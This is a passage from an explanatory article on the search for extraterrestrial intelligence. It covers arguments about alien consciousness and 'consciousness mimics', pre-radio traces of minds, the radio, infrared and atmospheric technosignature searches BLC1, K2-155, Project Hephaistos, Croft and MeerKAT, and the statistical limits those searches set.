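The choice of comparison group is harder to defend. Among things that contain carbon, for example, humans are special because they are conscious and coal is not. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that their principle applies only when we don't already know who is conscious, as with sophisticated aliens.

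There is also a selection effect, because only a conscious being can discover that it is conscious. Even if only one sophisticated species in a thousand had experiences, every being who noticed having them would belong to such a species, so we would not be surprisingly lucky to find ourselves conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober avoid this problem by defining observers by their behaviour, which includes unconscious species. Someone who rejects that definition can reasonably reject the first step. The second step does not depend on luck, so it would still give some support to treating similar behaviour as a sign of similar experience.

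Another objection is that consciousness may need particular materials. Brains rely on many chemical details, such as nitric oxide spreading through tissue, that other materials might not reproduce. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a 2026 draft by the same two philosophers, argues that different materials can support consciousness. Its premises are that the universe contains many sophisticated species, that these are made of substantially different materials, and that some of the differently built ones are conscious. The last premise relies on the Copernican principle, so the argument will not persuade someone who doubts that principle because of the chemistry.

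### Machines that replace their makers

Technology could outlast the species that built it, so a signal might come from machines. Schwitzgebel and Pober make an exception for what they call consciousness mimics, systems that look conscious because someone designed or selected them to resemble conscious beings for an audience. A toy is built to say "hello" because children will recognise the greeting, so the sound is no evidence that the toy wants to greet anyone. They extend this argument to current language models, which learn to reproduce patterns in human writing. They conclude that humanlike behaviour is poor evidence of experience in such systems, not that the systems lack it.

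Schwitzgebel and Pober would assume that a sufficiently sophisticated alien space probe was conscious, because it would probably not be a mimic. Its makers would want it to explore, repair itself and deal with emergencies, and would have little reason to make it imitate anyone.

Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) argue that mimicry may be an important enough difference to keep the Copernican principle from implying that mimics are conscious. The principle might seem to imply this if most intelligent systems in the universe were mimics, since we would then be special if mimics weren't conscious.

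If a simple radio beacon keeps transmitting after its builders have died, the argument applies to the builders but not to the beacon, because the beacon does nothing sophisticated.

### Traces of minds before radio

The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, and radio has existed for only the last 0.003% of that time. DeMarines proposes studying "noosignatures", structured traces that we can recognise as the work of a mind even when we no longer know what they meant. Examples include chipped flints and the undeciphered script of the ancient Indus Valley.

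Stone tools show increasing skill over time. By about 2.6 million years ago, toolmakers were breaking stones with controlled, directed blows. By about 1.8 million years ago, they were making symmetrical hand axes to a pattern passed down through generations. Pierced beads and geometric markings appeared between roughly 500,000 and 100,000 years ago, and writing appeared about 5,000 years ago.

DeMarines suggests measuring such objects with the assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build something from its basic parts. For example, BANANA takes five steps if you add one letter at a time, but four if you make NA once and use it twice. The idea is that objects with a high enough index are too complex to form by chance. DeMarines expects the index to rise through the archaeological record, but researchers have not yet applied it systematically to tools or other human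 artefacts.

A high assembly index would not necessarily show that a mind was involved. Researchers developed the measure to detect life, and living cells make complex proteins without thought. Likavčan (2026), in *Substrate-Agnostic 3x*, points out that many organisms, including corals, worms and beavers, reshape their surroundings, which makes the line between signs of life and signs of technology partly a matter of convention. It is also unclear how a telescope could measure the index of anything on a distant planet.

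Some early human activities affected the whole planet. DeMarines cites an estimate that 70% to 84% of the reactive nitrogen people have released came before industrialisation, starting with the first farms. But in one model, astronomers could detect farming's effect on a distant planet's nitrogen cycle only if the farms fed 30 to 100 billion people. We would probably have to visit a planet to find traces of a smaller society.

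Few astrobiologists study this stage of evolution. The 2026 Astrobiology Science Conference, the largest in the field, had 23 sessions on biosignatures, with an estimated 300 to 450 abstracts. DeMarines counted one session and 14 abstracts on technosignatures, and no sessions and one abstract on intelligence. This is a limited sample, since people who study animal minds or ancient tools have their own meetings. DeMarines partly blames a definition that a committee proposed in 2018 for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Under that definition, intelligence is the ability to build technology that astronomers could detect, which would exclude every human who lived before radio.

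## How technology could be recognised from a distance

Telescopes could detect some kinds of engineering around other stars, but not stone tools or nervous systems. To recognise such engineering, astronomers need to know how strong a signal each kind would produce and what else could look the same.

### Narrowband radio

Most radio searches look for a signal confined to a very narrow range of frequencies. Natural sources rarely produce one. The atoms or molecules in a gas cloud move at different speeds, and the Doppler effect shifts the frequency of each by a different amount. Near 1,420 megahertz, where hydrogen emits, a spread in speed of only 100 metres per second widens the emission to about 470 hertz. One of the narrowest known natural emissions, about 550 hertz wide, comes from a maser, a gas cloud that amplifies microwaves as a laser amplifies light. Searches can resolve about 1 hertz,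 and ordinary transmitters can produce signals that narrow.

Wright and colleagues treat a signal about 1 hertz wide as certain to be technological. Such signals usually come from human technology, however. Satellites, aircraft and microwave ovens all cause radio interference, as Starr (2026) notes in *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention*.

One way to reject human signals is to check whether the frequency drifts. If a transmitter is accelerating relative to the telescope, its signal drifts at a rate of

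drift = frequency × acceleration / c

where c is the speed of light. Earth's rotation alone can accelerate a telescope by about 0.03 metres per second squared, which at 1,148 megahertz gives a drift of about 0.1 hertz per second. A steady transmitter on the ground nearby shows no drift, because it turns with the telescope.

Astronomers also point the telescope away from the star to see whether the signal disappears. A signal from the star should, while local interference usually remains.

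### Two signals that passed the early checks

In April 2019 the Breakthrough Listen project found a promising signal in data from the Parkes telescope in Australia, which was observing Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. The signal, BLC1, was at 982 megahertz and less than 4 hertz wide. It drifted smoothly for about five hours and did not clearly appear when the telescope pointed at other objects.

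Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, tried to explain the drift by the motion of cars, aircraft, satellites and space probes, but none moved in the right way for long enough. But the frequency of an electronic oscillator can also drift, for example as its temperature changes. The team found dozens of similar signals at other frequencies, mathematically related to those of clock oscillators common in electronic devices. They concluded that local signals had mixed in some equipment and produced BLC1 at a combination of their frequencies. Nothing like it reappeared when they observed the star again in 2020 and 2021.

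BLC1 passed the direction check partly because of the observing schedule. The telescope was being used to study the star's flares, so it spent 30 minutes on Proxima Centauri for every 5 minutes elsewhere. The interference happened to vary in step with these changes of target.

FAST, a 500-metre dish in China, can check whether a signal comes from the direction of a star without moving. It has 19 beams, so one can point at the star while the other 18 observe the sky around it. In *A Wavelet-Integrated Search Pipeline for Narrowband Technosignatures in FAST Observations*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to search FAST's 2021 observations of 33 planetary systems. They started with 139,127 detections, and comparing the beams left 803 candidates. After inspecting these by eye, they kept two, one of which earlier researchers had attributed to interference.

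The other signal came from the direction of K2-155, a red dwarf about 238 light years away with a planet near its habitable zone. The signal drifted by 0.038 hertz per second and appeared only in the beam pointed at the star. But FAST records two polarisations (orientations of the radio wave), and the signal was strong in one and absent from the other. A distant transmitter could produce this pattern if its polarisation happened to line up with the receiver's.

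FAST also detected similar features near the same frequency, and mainly in the same polarisation, when it pointed at three other stars that day, including K2-18, which is harder to explain. The features were not identical to the K2-155 signal, since one hardly drifted and another was very weak. Li and colleagues call the K2-155 signal a low-priority candidate and think it is more likely to be interference, but they have not identified the source.

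An unexplained signal is not very surprising after a search this large. If the checks wrongly passed one piece of interference in 100,000, we would expect about one of the 139,127 detections to survive.

### How far away Earth could be noticed

In *Earth Detecting Earth* (2025), Sheikh, Huston and colleagues calculated how far away we could detect a planet like ours with current instruments or ones in development. They measured the strength of radio transmitters by EIRP (equivalent isotropic radiated power), the power that a transmitter radiating equally in all directions would need to look as bright as the real one does from within its beam. The radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, which astronomers used to study planets and asteroids, transmitted about 1 megawatt. Its dish focused this into a beam with an EIRP of 20 million megawatts, but the beam covered only about one part in 20 million of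 the sky.

The greatest distance at which a telescope can detect a transmitter is

d = √(EIRP / (4π × SNR × SEFD)) × (τ / Δν)^(1/4)

Here SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio needed for detection (five in this study), SEFD measures the telescope's own noise, τ is the observing time and Δν is the signal's bandwidth. Detecting a signal from twice as far away takes four times the power or sixteen times the observing time. The radio figures below assume an hour of observing with the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope under construction.

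| Signal from Earth | Greatest distance (light years) |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar | 12,000 |
| Radio transmissions to space probes | 65 |
| Laser beam to a spacecraft | 5.9 |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution | 5.7 |
| Mobile-phone networks | 4.0 |
| City lights | 0.036 |

The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light years away, which is too far for us to detect mobile-phone networks there. We could detect the laser and the pollution only if they came from Proxima Centauri or its two companion stars. A civilisation exactly like ours could therefore live around almost any star without our noticing, unless one of its radio beams pointed at us.

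Leakage from phones, television and radio stations is less distinctive than a narrowband signal because it can spread over millions of hertz, and stars and planets naturally produce plenty of broadband radio noise. Earth's transmitters are unevenly spread over its surface, so a distant observer might see the leakage rise and fall as Earth turned. That pattern would not be enough to show that the signal was artificial, because Jupiter's natural radio bursts also follow its rotation.

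Lasers could be much easier to notice if someone aimed them at us. Technology from the year 2000 could produce pulses that briefly outshine the Sun by orders of magnitude. Searches look for flashes lasting billionths of a second, which no star is known to produce. However, particles from space make similar flashes when they hit Earth's atmosphere, and detectors have glitches, so observers often require two detectors or telescopes to record the same flash. A continuous laser would add a narrow bright line to a star's spectrum, which could be confused with natural emission from the star or Earth's air. Humans do not regularly send powerful laser pulses to other stars, so a search for such pulses would probably miss a planet like ours.

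### Industrial gases

Burning fuel produces nitrogen dioxide, but so do lightning and processes involving soil microbes. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people have used in refrigerators, are much better evidence of industry because they have only very small natural sources. However, they are harder to find because they absorb mainly mid-infrared light, which the proposed Habitable Worlds Observatory would not cover.

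The estimate that nitrogen dioxide could be detected from 5.7 light years away is probably too optimistic. Sheikh and colleagues assumed clear skies and a concentration of 113 parts per billion, which they say was the global peak, reached in 1980. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis, 2025) uses 2 parts per billion for nitrogen oxides in today's air.

One study examines ten detailed scenarios for Earth's technology in 1,000 years, each a plausible continuation of the present, and considers what future instruments could detect from about 33 light years away.

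| Instrument | Possible sign | Scenarios (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Habitable Worlds Observatory | Raised carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide | 7 |
| Habitable Worlds Observatory | Very bright city lights | 2 |
| Radio telescopes | A beacon meant for other civilisations | 2 |
| LIFE, a proposed infrared mission | CFCs and other industrial gases | 5 |
| A telescope using the Sun's gravity as a lens | Structures covering most of a planet | 5 |

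The two scenarios with bright cities have about 250 and 800 times as much artificial light as Earth does now. The Square Kilometre Array would need 50 milliseconds to detect a beacon with an effective isotropic radiated power of 100,000 megawatts, about 0.1% of the civilisation's total power use. It would need about 8.5 minutes to detect a beacon a hundredth as powerful, because detection time is inversely proportional to the square of the beacon's power.

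More technology does not always make a planet easier to recognise. In three of the ten scenarios, the spectrum of Earth's air is the same as it was before farming began. One of these three has the fastest growth in energy use of all the scenarios, but its technology has spread across Mars and through the atmosphere of Venus, and the Habitable Worlds Observatory would find nothing artificial in Earth's air.

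Nobody knows how likely each future is, or whether alien technology would resemble any of them, so these counts are not probabilities. The most common sign in the table, high carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide together, is also uncertain evidence of technology. Researchers have yet to work out which natural processes could produce it, and frequent lightning in a carbon dioxide-rich atmosphere is one obvious possibility. In two of the seven scenarios, the increases are so small that Haqq-Misra and colleagues think they might not convince anyone. They conclude that close-up pictures from a probe would be the most definitive test.

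### Waste heat

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for civilisations that collect much of their star's light. Any structure that absorbs starlight must eventually give off the same amount of energy, mostly as heat, or it would keep getting hotter. A swarm of collectors around a star, known as a Dyson sphere, would glow in the infrared at wavelengths of about 10 to 30 micrometres if its temperature were between 100 and 300 K. The star would look dimmer than usual.

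Warm dust around a star has much the same effect. Young stars often have dusty discs, and collisions between planets can make dust around older ones.

*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years and found seven whose infrared glow resembled that of a partial Dyson sphere. All seven were red dwarfs, with extra infrared equal to 7% to 17% of the star's light. Dust did not easily explain this, because red dwarfs with that much warm dust normally show signs of youth. The third *Project Hephaistos* paper (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) found that the candidates were otherwise ordinary adult red dwarfs.

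The infrared might not have come from these stars. The WISE space telescope, which recorded it, blurs together objects less than about 6 arcseconds (1/600 of a degree) apart at a wavelength of 12 micrometres. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources close to three of the seven stars. Red dwarfs seldom emit detectable radio waves steadily, but many galaxies do. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) describes the possibility that all seven stars lie in front of distant galaxies full of hot dust.

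In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope to photograph two of the candidates that had no radio source. In both images a galaxy billions of light years away appeared about one arcsecond from the star. The star was brighter at 5.6 micrometres, but the galaxy was brighter at 10 and 15 micrometres. A Dyson sphere or dusty disc would have looked like a single point.

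The search covered so many stars that two such close alignments could be expected by chance. Circles with a radius of one arcsecond around 5 million stars cover about 1.2 square degrees in total. If there are one or two suitable galaxies per square degree, about two should fall inside those circles.

The other five candidates need equally sharp images. Meanwhile, astronomers can check whether an object's position shifts between visible and infrared light, as it should if a second object produces the infrared. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) calls this the best test available from existing data. Zackrisson and colleagues report evidence of such shifts for most of the seven, which makes background galaxies the most likely explanation for the rest as well.

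### Objects in the solar system

A probe that had reached the solar system would be much closer than any of these stars, but we could still miss it. Radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, because the signal spreads on the way to the object and again on the way back. The spacecraft easiest to detect by radar was Echo 2, a reflective balloon 41 metres across. According to Sheikh and colleagues, the Arecibo radar could have detected it out to 0.145 au, about 56 times as far as the Moon but not as far as Venus or Mars.

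An artificial object on the surface of another world could stand out because metal reflects more light than most rock. But the best camera now orbiting the Moon could pick out something the size of an Apollo lander only from within about 8,600 kilometres. Researchers would also have to distinguish any unusual object from natural rocks and from our own debris, such as old rocket stages orbiting the Sun.

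The comet 3I/ATLAS, discovered in July 2025, was the third known object to enter the solar system from interstellar space. *Search for alien technology on Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty* (Mogensen, 2026) reports that Sofia Sheikh and colleagues listened to it for several hours with the Allen Telescope Array in California and found no narrowband signals. It also behaved like a comet, releasing gas that contained methanol and carbon dioxide, which is stronger evidence that it was natural than its silence, since a dead probe would also be silent. Sheikh told Mogensen that all the evidence pointed to an icy rock and that the search was good practice for future interstellar objects.

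Official reviews of unidentified aerial phenomena have not found alien technology. A NASA study team reported in 2023 that it had seen no evidence of an extraterrestrial origin and that much of the data was poor. In 2024 a US Defense Department office that reviewed government investigations going back to 1945 also reported no evidence of alien technology, and it attributed most sightings to ordinary objects and phenomena.

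### Whether technology is easier to find than microbes

Wright and colleagues argue that technosignatures may be more abundant, longer-lived, easier to detect and less ambiguous than biosignatures. They present this only as a possibility, and conclude that neither kind of search is clearly better.

Whether technosignatures could outnumber biosignatures depends mainly on whether technology spreads. If technology arises on one inhabited planet in a million, and each site with technology lasts as long as a biosphere, each technological species would have to spread to more than a million sites for technosignatures to be more common. The galaxy has more than enough stars for this, and in some models even slow ships could settle all of it in much less than its present age. Wright and colleagues calculate that if technology spreads, it could be up to about 10 billion times as common as the Drake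 equation suggests. But the models show only that technology could spread between stars, and nobody has observed it happening.

Their case for longevity includes several reasons to distrust Earth's short record:

- A catastrophe might interrupt a civilisation's signals without ending them, if survivors rebuilt.
- Another species might develop technology after humans died out.
- Solar panels on an airless moon could remain recognisable for perhaps hundreds of millions of years after their builders were gone.
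- There could even have been an earlier technological species on Earth, since artefacts more than about 4 million years old would probably not have survived for us to find, as Vidal and colleagues point out.

These are reasons to think technology could last a long time, but they are not evidence that it usually does. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) note in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* that nobody knows how long technology typically lasts, even to the nearest power of ten.

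If signals begin at a steady rate, the chance of detecting one is proportional to how long it lasts. Suppose a million civilisations transmit for 100 years each and one transmits for a billion years. The short-lived ones transmit for 100 million years in total, so a signal we detect has about a 10 in 11 chance of coming from the long-lived one. If there were 100 million short-lived civilisations instead, the chance would be about 10 in 11 that the signal came from one of them.

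Balbi and Grimaldi model how long signals last by making the probability of each duration L proportional to L^(−α), so long-lived signals are rarer when α is larger. When α is between 1 and 2, the first signal we detect could easily have lasted up to a billion years. When α is 3, there is a 95% chance that it lasts less than 20 years. The 20-year figure is based on a minimum signal duration of one year. If the minimum were 1,000 years, the figure would be 20,000 years.

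The model is based on "Lindy's law", the idea that the longer a technology has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. If the average remaining lifetime is proportional to a technology's age, α must be above 2, which favours short-lived signals. If the median is proportional to age instead, α only has to be above 1, and long-lived signals may dominate. Without data on alien technology, we can't tell which version applies, if either does.

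If most signals are short-lived, many more of them must occur for us to find one. In the model, about 10 billion would have to begin over the galaxy's history, roughly one a year, for one to be detectable from Earth today. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) similarly concludes that signals lasting about 1,000 years are detectable only if nearly every nearby star system has produced one, or if something caused them all to begin recently.

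Wright and colleagues are right that technology could be much easier to detect than life, because life can alter only its own planet, while a civilisation could in principle use the whole energy output of a star. But none of the ten future Earths comes close to using that much energy, and the present Earth would be hard to notice from even the nearest stars.

The claim that technosignatures are less ambiguous than biosignatures is strongest for narrowband radio. For BLC1 and the K2-155 signal, the only serious alternative to alien technology was human interference, which astronomers can test for by observing again, ideally with a telescope on another continent. Ruling out all the lifeless chemistry that might occur on K2-18 b is much harder. Waste heat doesn't have this advantage over biosignatures, because dust and distant galaxies can be mistaken for it.

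### What a confirmed technosignature would establish

A narrowband signal from another star, confirmed by several observatories, would show that life had begun elsewhere, almost certainly independently of ours, and that some of it had become intelligent enough to build a transmitter. It would be evidence about f_l, f_i and f_c at once, and much stronger evidence about intelligence than discovering microbes would be.

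The builders of a detected technology might no longer be alive, especially if astronomers found a Dyson sphere or an abandoned probe rather than a signal. An industrial gas would still be evidence of life but weaker evidence of intelligence, because unfamiliar organisms might make a compound that only factories make on Earth.

A plain radio tone would be only indirect evidence of sentience, because it depends on the disputed argument that beings who behave in such complex ways are probably conscious. If the transmitter's builders evolved as we did, they probably shared their planet with many other animals, some of which may have been sentient without building anything we could detect.

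## What the searches for technology have ruled out

No search has yet confirmed a technosignature. A failed search can still rule out signals, but only those that astronomers can show it would have detected.

### From silence to a limit

Astronomers start with the weakest signal their telescope could have detected. They express it as a flux F, the power that falls on each square metre at Earth. A signal that spreads equally in all directions has covered a sphere of area 4πd² by the time it has travelled a distance d, so the weakest transmitter they could have detected has

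EIRP = 4πd² × F

The same observation therefore gives a weaker limit for more distant stars. In the search described in *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026), an array of antennas in California could have detected a transmitter of about 10¹⁴ watts at 33 light years, 10¹⁶ watts at 330 light years, or 10¹⁸ watts at 3,300 light years. The data can support a strict limit for the few hundred stars within 33 light years, or a looser one for the roughly 100 million within 3,300 light years.

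Every limit also applies only to the frequencies the telescope recorded, and depends on how much of the time the transmitter is on and pointed at Earth. If a beacon transmits for one minute in every hundred, a single brief observation has about a 99% chance of missing it.

### Listening to K2-18 b

*A Narrowband Technosignature Search toward the Hycean Candidate K2-18 b* (Tremblay, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for technology on K2-18 b, the planet whose atmosphere may contain dimethyl sulfide. In late 2023 the team observed the planet for 10 minutes on each of 13 occasions with the Very Large Array in New Mexico, and for 5 minutes in each of three frequency bands with MeerKAT, an array of 64 dishes in South Africa. The observations covered less than two and a half hours of the planet's 33-day orbit.

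MeerKAT could have detected a narrowband transmitter with an EIRP of 1.1 to 1.6 trillion watts, depending on the band. This is less than a tenth of the Arecibo radar's EIRP. At the planet's distance of 124 light years, the lower limit corresponds to a flux of about 6 × 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre. The VLA was about a tenth as sensitive, with limits of 13 to 23 trillion watts.

The two telescopes recorded about 21 million detections. The team removed known interference, signals that did not drift in frequency, and signals that also appeared in beams pointed at other stars. They inspected the remaining 86 by eye and attributed all of them to interference or equipment faults.

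These filters also limit what the search can rule out. The team discarded every detection more than 100 times as strong as the noise, because over 90% of the strong detections they checked came from equipment faults. They could therefore have discarded a signal from a transmitter brighter than about 10 trillion watts in the MeerKAT data, or 100 trillion watts in the VLA data, although the original detections are still on file. The search also didn't cover frequencies between about 1,670 and 2,400 megahertz. Arecibo's radar transmitted at 2,380 megahertz, so the search would have missed an exact copy of it on K2-18 b.

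The planet's orbit makes it a better target than most. It passes in front of its star, so Earth lies almost in the plane of that orbit. Tremblay and colleagues cite an estimate that almost 80% of Earth's leakage from powerful transmitters, such as those that contact space probes, stays near the plane of Earth's orbit. If another species also explored its neighbouring planets, its transmissions would point towards Earth more often than if they were aimed at random. But at this distance, only a signal as bright as a planetary radar's would be detectable.

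The result rules out a transmitter on K2-18 b that was sending a signal a few hertz wide toward Earth during those sessions, within the observed bands and range of power. It has no bearing on whether microbes made dimethyl sulfide there. A lifeless planet and a planet full of microbes would both be silent, so the Bayes factor between them is 1. The silence is only slight evidence against technology. If a technological species on K2-18 b had a 1 in 100 chance of producing a signal that this search would detect, finding nothing lowers the odds of such a species by 1%.

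### One detection among 32,666 stars

Modern transmitters often spread their power over a wide range of frequencies, and searches for narrow tones are not designed to find such signals. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, instead looked for the total radio power coming from each star. All the stars are within 100 parsecs (326 light years). The data came from the VLA Sky Survey, which imaged most of the sky at 2 to 4 gigahertz between 2017 and 2026. Each star appears in up to four images, each recording only a few seconds.

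Many natural radio sources are also broadband. In the first round of images, 51 stars coincided with a radio source. Fifty of those stars are known natural emitters, such as flaring red dwarfs and close pairs of active stars, and the source at the remaining star's position is probably an unrelated background object.

Because red dwarfs flare so often, Croft counted a detection from one as a possible transmitter only if it exceeded 10¹⁰ watts per hertz, brighter than any natural flare in the survey. Croft applied the same threshold to other stars that seemed to have companions, and excluded known strong emitters. This left 32,666 apparently single stars, ranging from somewhat cooler than the Sun to much hotter, where a steady signal of any strength would count.

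A steady radio signal came from a source about 1.8 arcseconds from one of the stars. Measurements at blank positions nearby showed that about 1.3 such coincidences should occur by chance. Croft still counted the source as a possible transmitter, which makes the limit more cautious.

With no detections, the 3/N rule would apply. With one detection, the upper limit is the expected number μ that would leave a 5% chance of seeing one or none:

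e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.05

The solution is μ = 4.7. Dividing by 32,666 gives 0.000145, so with 95% confidence fewer than 1.5 in 10,000 of these stars have a steady transmitter above 10⁹ watts per hertz. A transmitter at that threshold would have an EIRP of 2 × 10¹⁸ watts if its power were spread evenly over the 2-gigahertz band. The limit weakens to 0.13% at 10⁸ watts per hertz and 5.3% at 10⁷, because the survey could detect fainter transmitters only around the nearer stars.

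Croft adopted the stricter rule for stars with companions after noticing that the detections clustered among such stars. The rule makes sense because an unseen companion is often an active red dwarf, but choosing it after seeing the data could make the search look cleaner than it was. Without the rule, there would have been seven detections among 46,206 stars and a limit of 2.8 in 10,000, so the rule changes the limit by only a factor of two.

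Earth's radio leakage would be far too faint for this search to detect. The median limit on a single star is 4 × 10⁸ watts per hertz, about a million times the roughly 400 watts per hertz that Michael Garrett estimates all of Earth's transmitters leak together. The comparison is rough because Garrett's estimate is for frequencies of about 1 to 2 gigahertz, just below Croft's band. At the survey's median sensitivity, Earth's leakage would be detectable only within about a quarter of a light year. Croft's best limit is for Barnard's star, 6 light years away, and even there the leakage would have to be nearly 600 times Earth's to be detected.

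Garrett also estimated the leakage from a civilisation that used a thousand times as much power as ours and leaked the same share of it. Croft could rule out such a civilisation around Barnard's star, but not around most of the other stars.

Transmitters that are usually off could also be much more common. If very bright transmitters, above about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ watts per hertz, are on 10% of the time, the survey limits them to at most 1.2 in 10,000 stars. For transmitters that are rarely on, the survey shows only that the share of stars with one, multiplied by the share of time it is on, is below 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Up to about 1% of the stars could therefore have a transmitter that is on for a thousandth of the time.

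### From nearby stars to galaxy clusters

Breakthrough Listen has used the MeerKAT telescope to search for narrowband signals since 2022, while other astronomers use it for their own projects. A separate set of computers copies the telescope's data and forms 64 beams at once, each aimed at a star or other target in view. Czech, MacMahon and colleagues (2026) checked that the system works by using it to detect radio transmissions from the James Webb Space Telescope (*Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT*).

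The survey has made about 1.2 million usable pointings, nearly all of them 290 seconds long. Many were repeat visits, so it has covered about 360,000 different objects. The original aim, according to *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (2021), was to observe a million nearby stars. At the current rate of about 29,000 new objects a month, the survey would reach a million in roughly two more years. But the team is still analysing most of the data, so not all of these pointings can yet be counted as failures to find a signal.

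In one finished part of the work, Yuri Uno and colleagues searched much farther away, in 18 galaxy clusters that MeerKAT happened to observe between July and December 2023. The clusters contain about 2 trillion stars, including some that drift between the galaxies. *The First Large-scale Search for Technosignatures in Galaxy Clusters with MeerKAT* (Cowing, 2026) reports that they found no candidate signals and concluded that fewer than about two in a trillion of these stars have a detectable transmitter that is always on, points at Earth and has an EIRP above 5 × 10²⁸ watts.

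That power is about 130 times the Sun's output. A transmitter that focused its signal into a beam as narrow as Arecibo's would need less, about 2.5 × 10²¹ watts, but that is still roughly 100 million times the power humanity uses. Such a narrow beam would also probably miss us unless someone aimed it here.

This search also discarded strong signals, with a cutoff at 40 times the noise. For some of the clusters, the cutoff excluded transmitters above about 3 × 10²⁸ watts, but detection in the farthest cluster required 5 × 10²⁸ watts. No single power was therefore within the accepted range for all 18 clusters, so the limit of two in a trillion is somewhat too strict.

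The table compares the limits from these searches with a limit that Danny Price and colleagues published in 2020, from a narrowband search with the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. The power limit from that search is for a star 163 light years away.

| Search | Stars | Type of signal | EIRP above which the limit holds (watts) | Largest share of stars with a transmitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
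| Price and colleagues | 1,005 | Narrowband | 7 × 10¹² | 0.6% |
| Croft, apparently single stars | 32,666 | Broadband | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.015% |
| Croft, nearly all stars | 205,981 | Broadband | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0023% |
| Uno and colleagues | About 2 trillion | Narrowband | 5 × 10²⁸ | 2 in a trillion |

Only the first of these searches could have detected a transmitter as bright as the Arecibo radar. It also sets the weakest limit on the share of stars with transmitters. Its results allow up to six such transmitters per thousand stars, even if all of them pointed at us constantly.

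The power in that row includes a correction from *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (Choza, Bautista and colleagues, 2023), which searched 97 nearby galaxies. The correction applies to software that several radio searches have used, and it makes the power limit 3.3 times weaker than the one Price's team first published. *An Extragalactic Widefield Search for Technosignatures with the Murchison Widefield Array* (Tremblay and Tingay, 2024) set limits for more than 1,300 other galaxies in a single field of view.

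### Galaxies full of waste heat

Astronomers can use infrared surveys to look for technology in other galaxies even if no one there is sending signals. If a civilisation captured most of the starlight in its galaxy, the waste heat would make the galaxy unusually bright in the infrared compared with its visible light.

In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues looked for such galaxies among about 100,000 that the WISE space telescope had observed. They found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85% of the starlight into waste heat. By the 3/N rule, fewer than about 3 in 100,000 galaxies like these contain such a civilisation. Fifty galaxies were bright enough in the infrared for the share to exceed 50%, but dust can also cause this brightness, and galaxies forming many stars contain a lot of it.

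Garrett tested 93 of the team's most promising candidates with radio data. Star formation makes a galaxy brighter in both infrared and radio, so the two usually rise together, whereas waste heat would add only infrared. Most of the candidates followed the normal pattern. Nine had weaker radio emission than expected, and the best-studied of these also seem to have natural explanations.

This is good evidence that civilisations rarely, if ever, capture nearly all the starlight in a galaxy, but it provides very little evidence about smaller projects. If a million civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars each enclosed one average star, they would capture only 0.001% of the starlight, too little to make a noticeable difference to the galaxy's total infrared glow.

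### How much of the search is done

In 2010 Jill Tarter and colleagues estimated what fraction of all possible radio signals astronomers had checked for. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) gives their estimate as between 5 × 10⁻²⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, depending on whether transmitters last for 100 years or 3 billion. If all the possible signals were the water in Earth's oceans, astronomers had checked between a drop and 2,100 litres.

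Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) made a more detailed estimate in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* They described a signal by eight quantities: its position in three dimensions, its power, frequency, bandwidth and polarisation, and how often it repeats. They calculated that several large radio surveys had together covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of this eight-dimensional space. The same fraction of the Earth's oceans would be some 7,700 litres, roughly enough to fill a large hot tub. They were replying to versions of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, that assume a thorough search has already taken place.

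The fraction is useful for comparing surveys, but it depends on how astronomers set the boundaries. Doubling the range of frequencies counted as part of the search would halve the fraction covered without changing what astronomers know. Houston, Siemion and Croft (2021), in *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI*, object that the calculation gives likely and unlikely signals the same weight, so much of the unsearched space may be where no signal would ever appear. They also note that the calculation is heavily weighted towards high frequencies.

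Searching a tiny fraction of the possibilities can still rule something out. The radio surveys show that most nearby stars do not have bright, permanent beacons aimed at Earth. Similarly, someone who scoops up 7,700 litres of seawater and finds no fish learns almost nothing about whales, but does know that not every bucketful contains a fish.

Astronomers have searched much more since 2018. Croft's survey added broadband signals, which the large narrowband surveys had mostly ignored, and MeerKAT has added hundreds of thousands of targets. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (Sheikh, Hort and colleagues, 2026) has begun to search the part of the sky directly opposite the Sun, where anyone watching could see Earth cross the Sun's face and so might have a reason to signal us. Even if all the new work had multiplied the fraction searched by a thousand, that fraction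 would still be only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, equivalent to the volume of three Olympic swimming pools out of all the oceans.

Much of the remaining gap in these searches is in observing time. Croft's images cover each star for less than half a minute in total, and a typical MeerKAT pointing lasts less than five minutes. If a beacon swept past Earth for one minute every day, a single MeerKAT pointing would have about a 0.4% chance of catching any part of the sweep.

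## Estimating how rare intelligent life is

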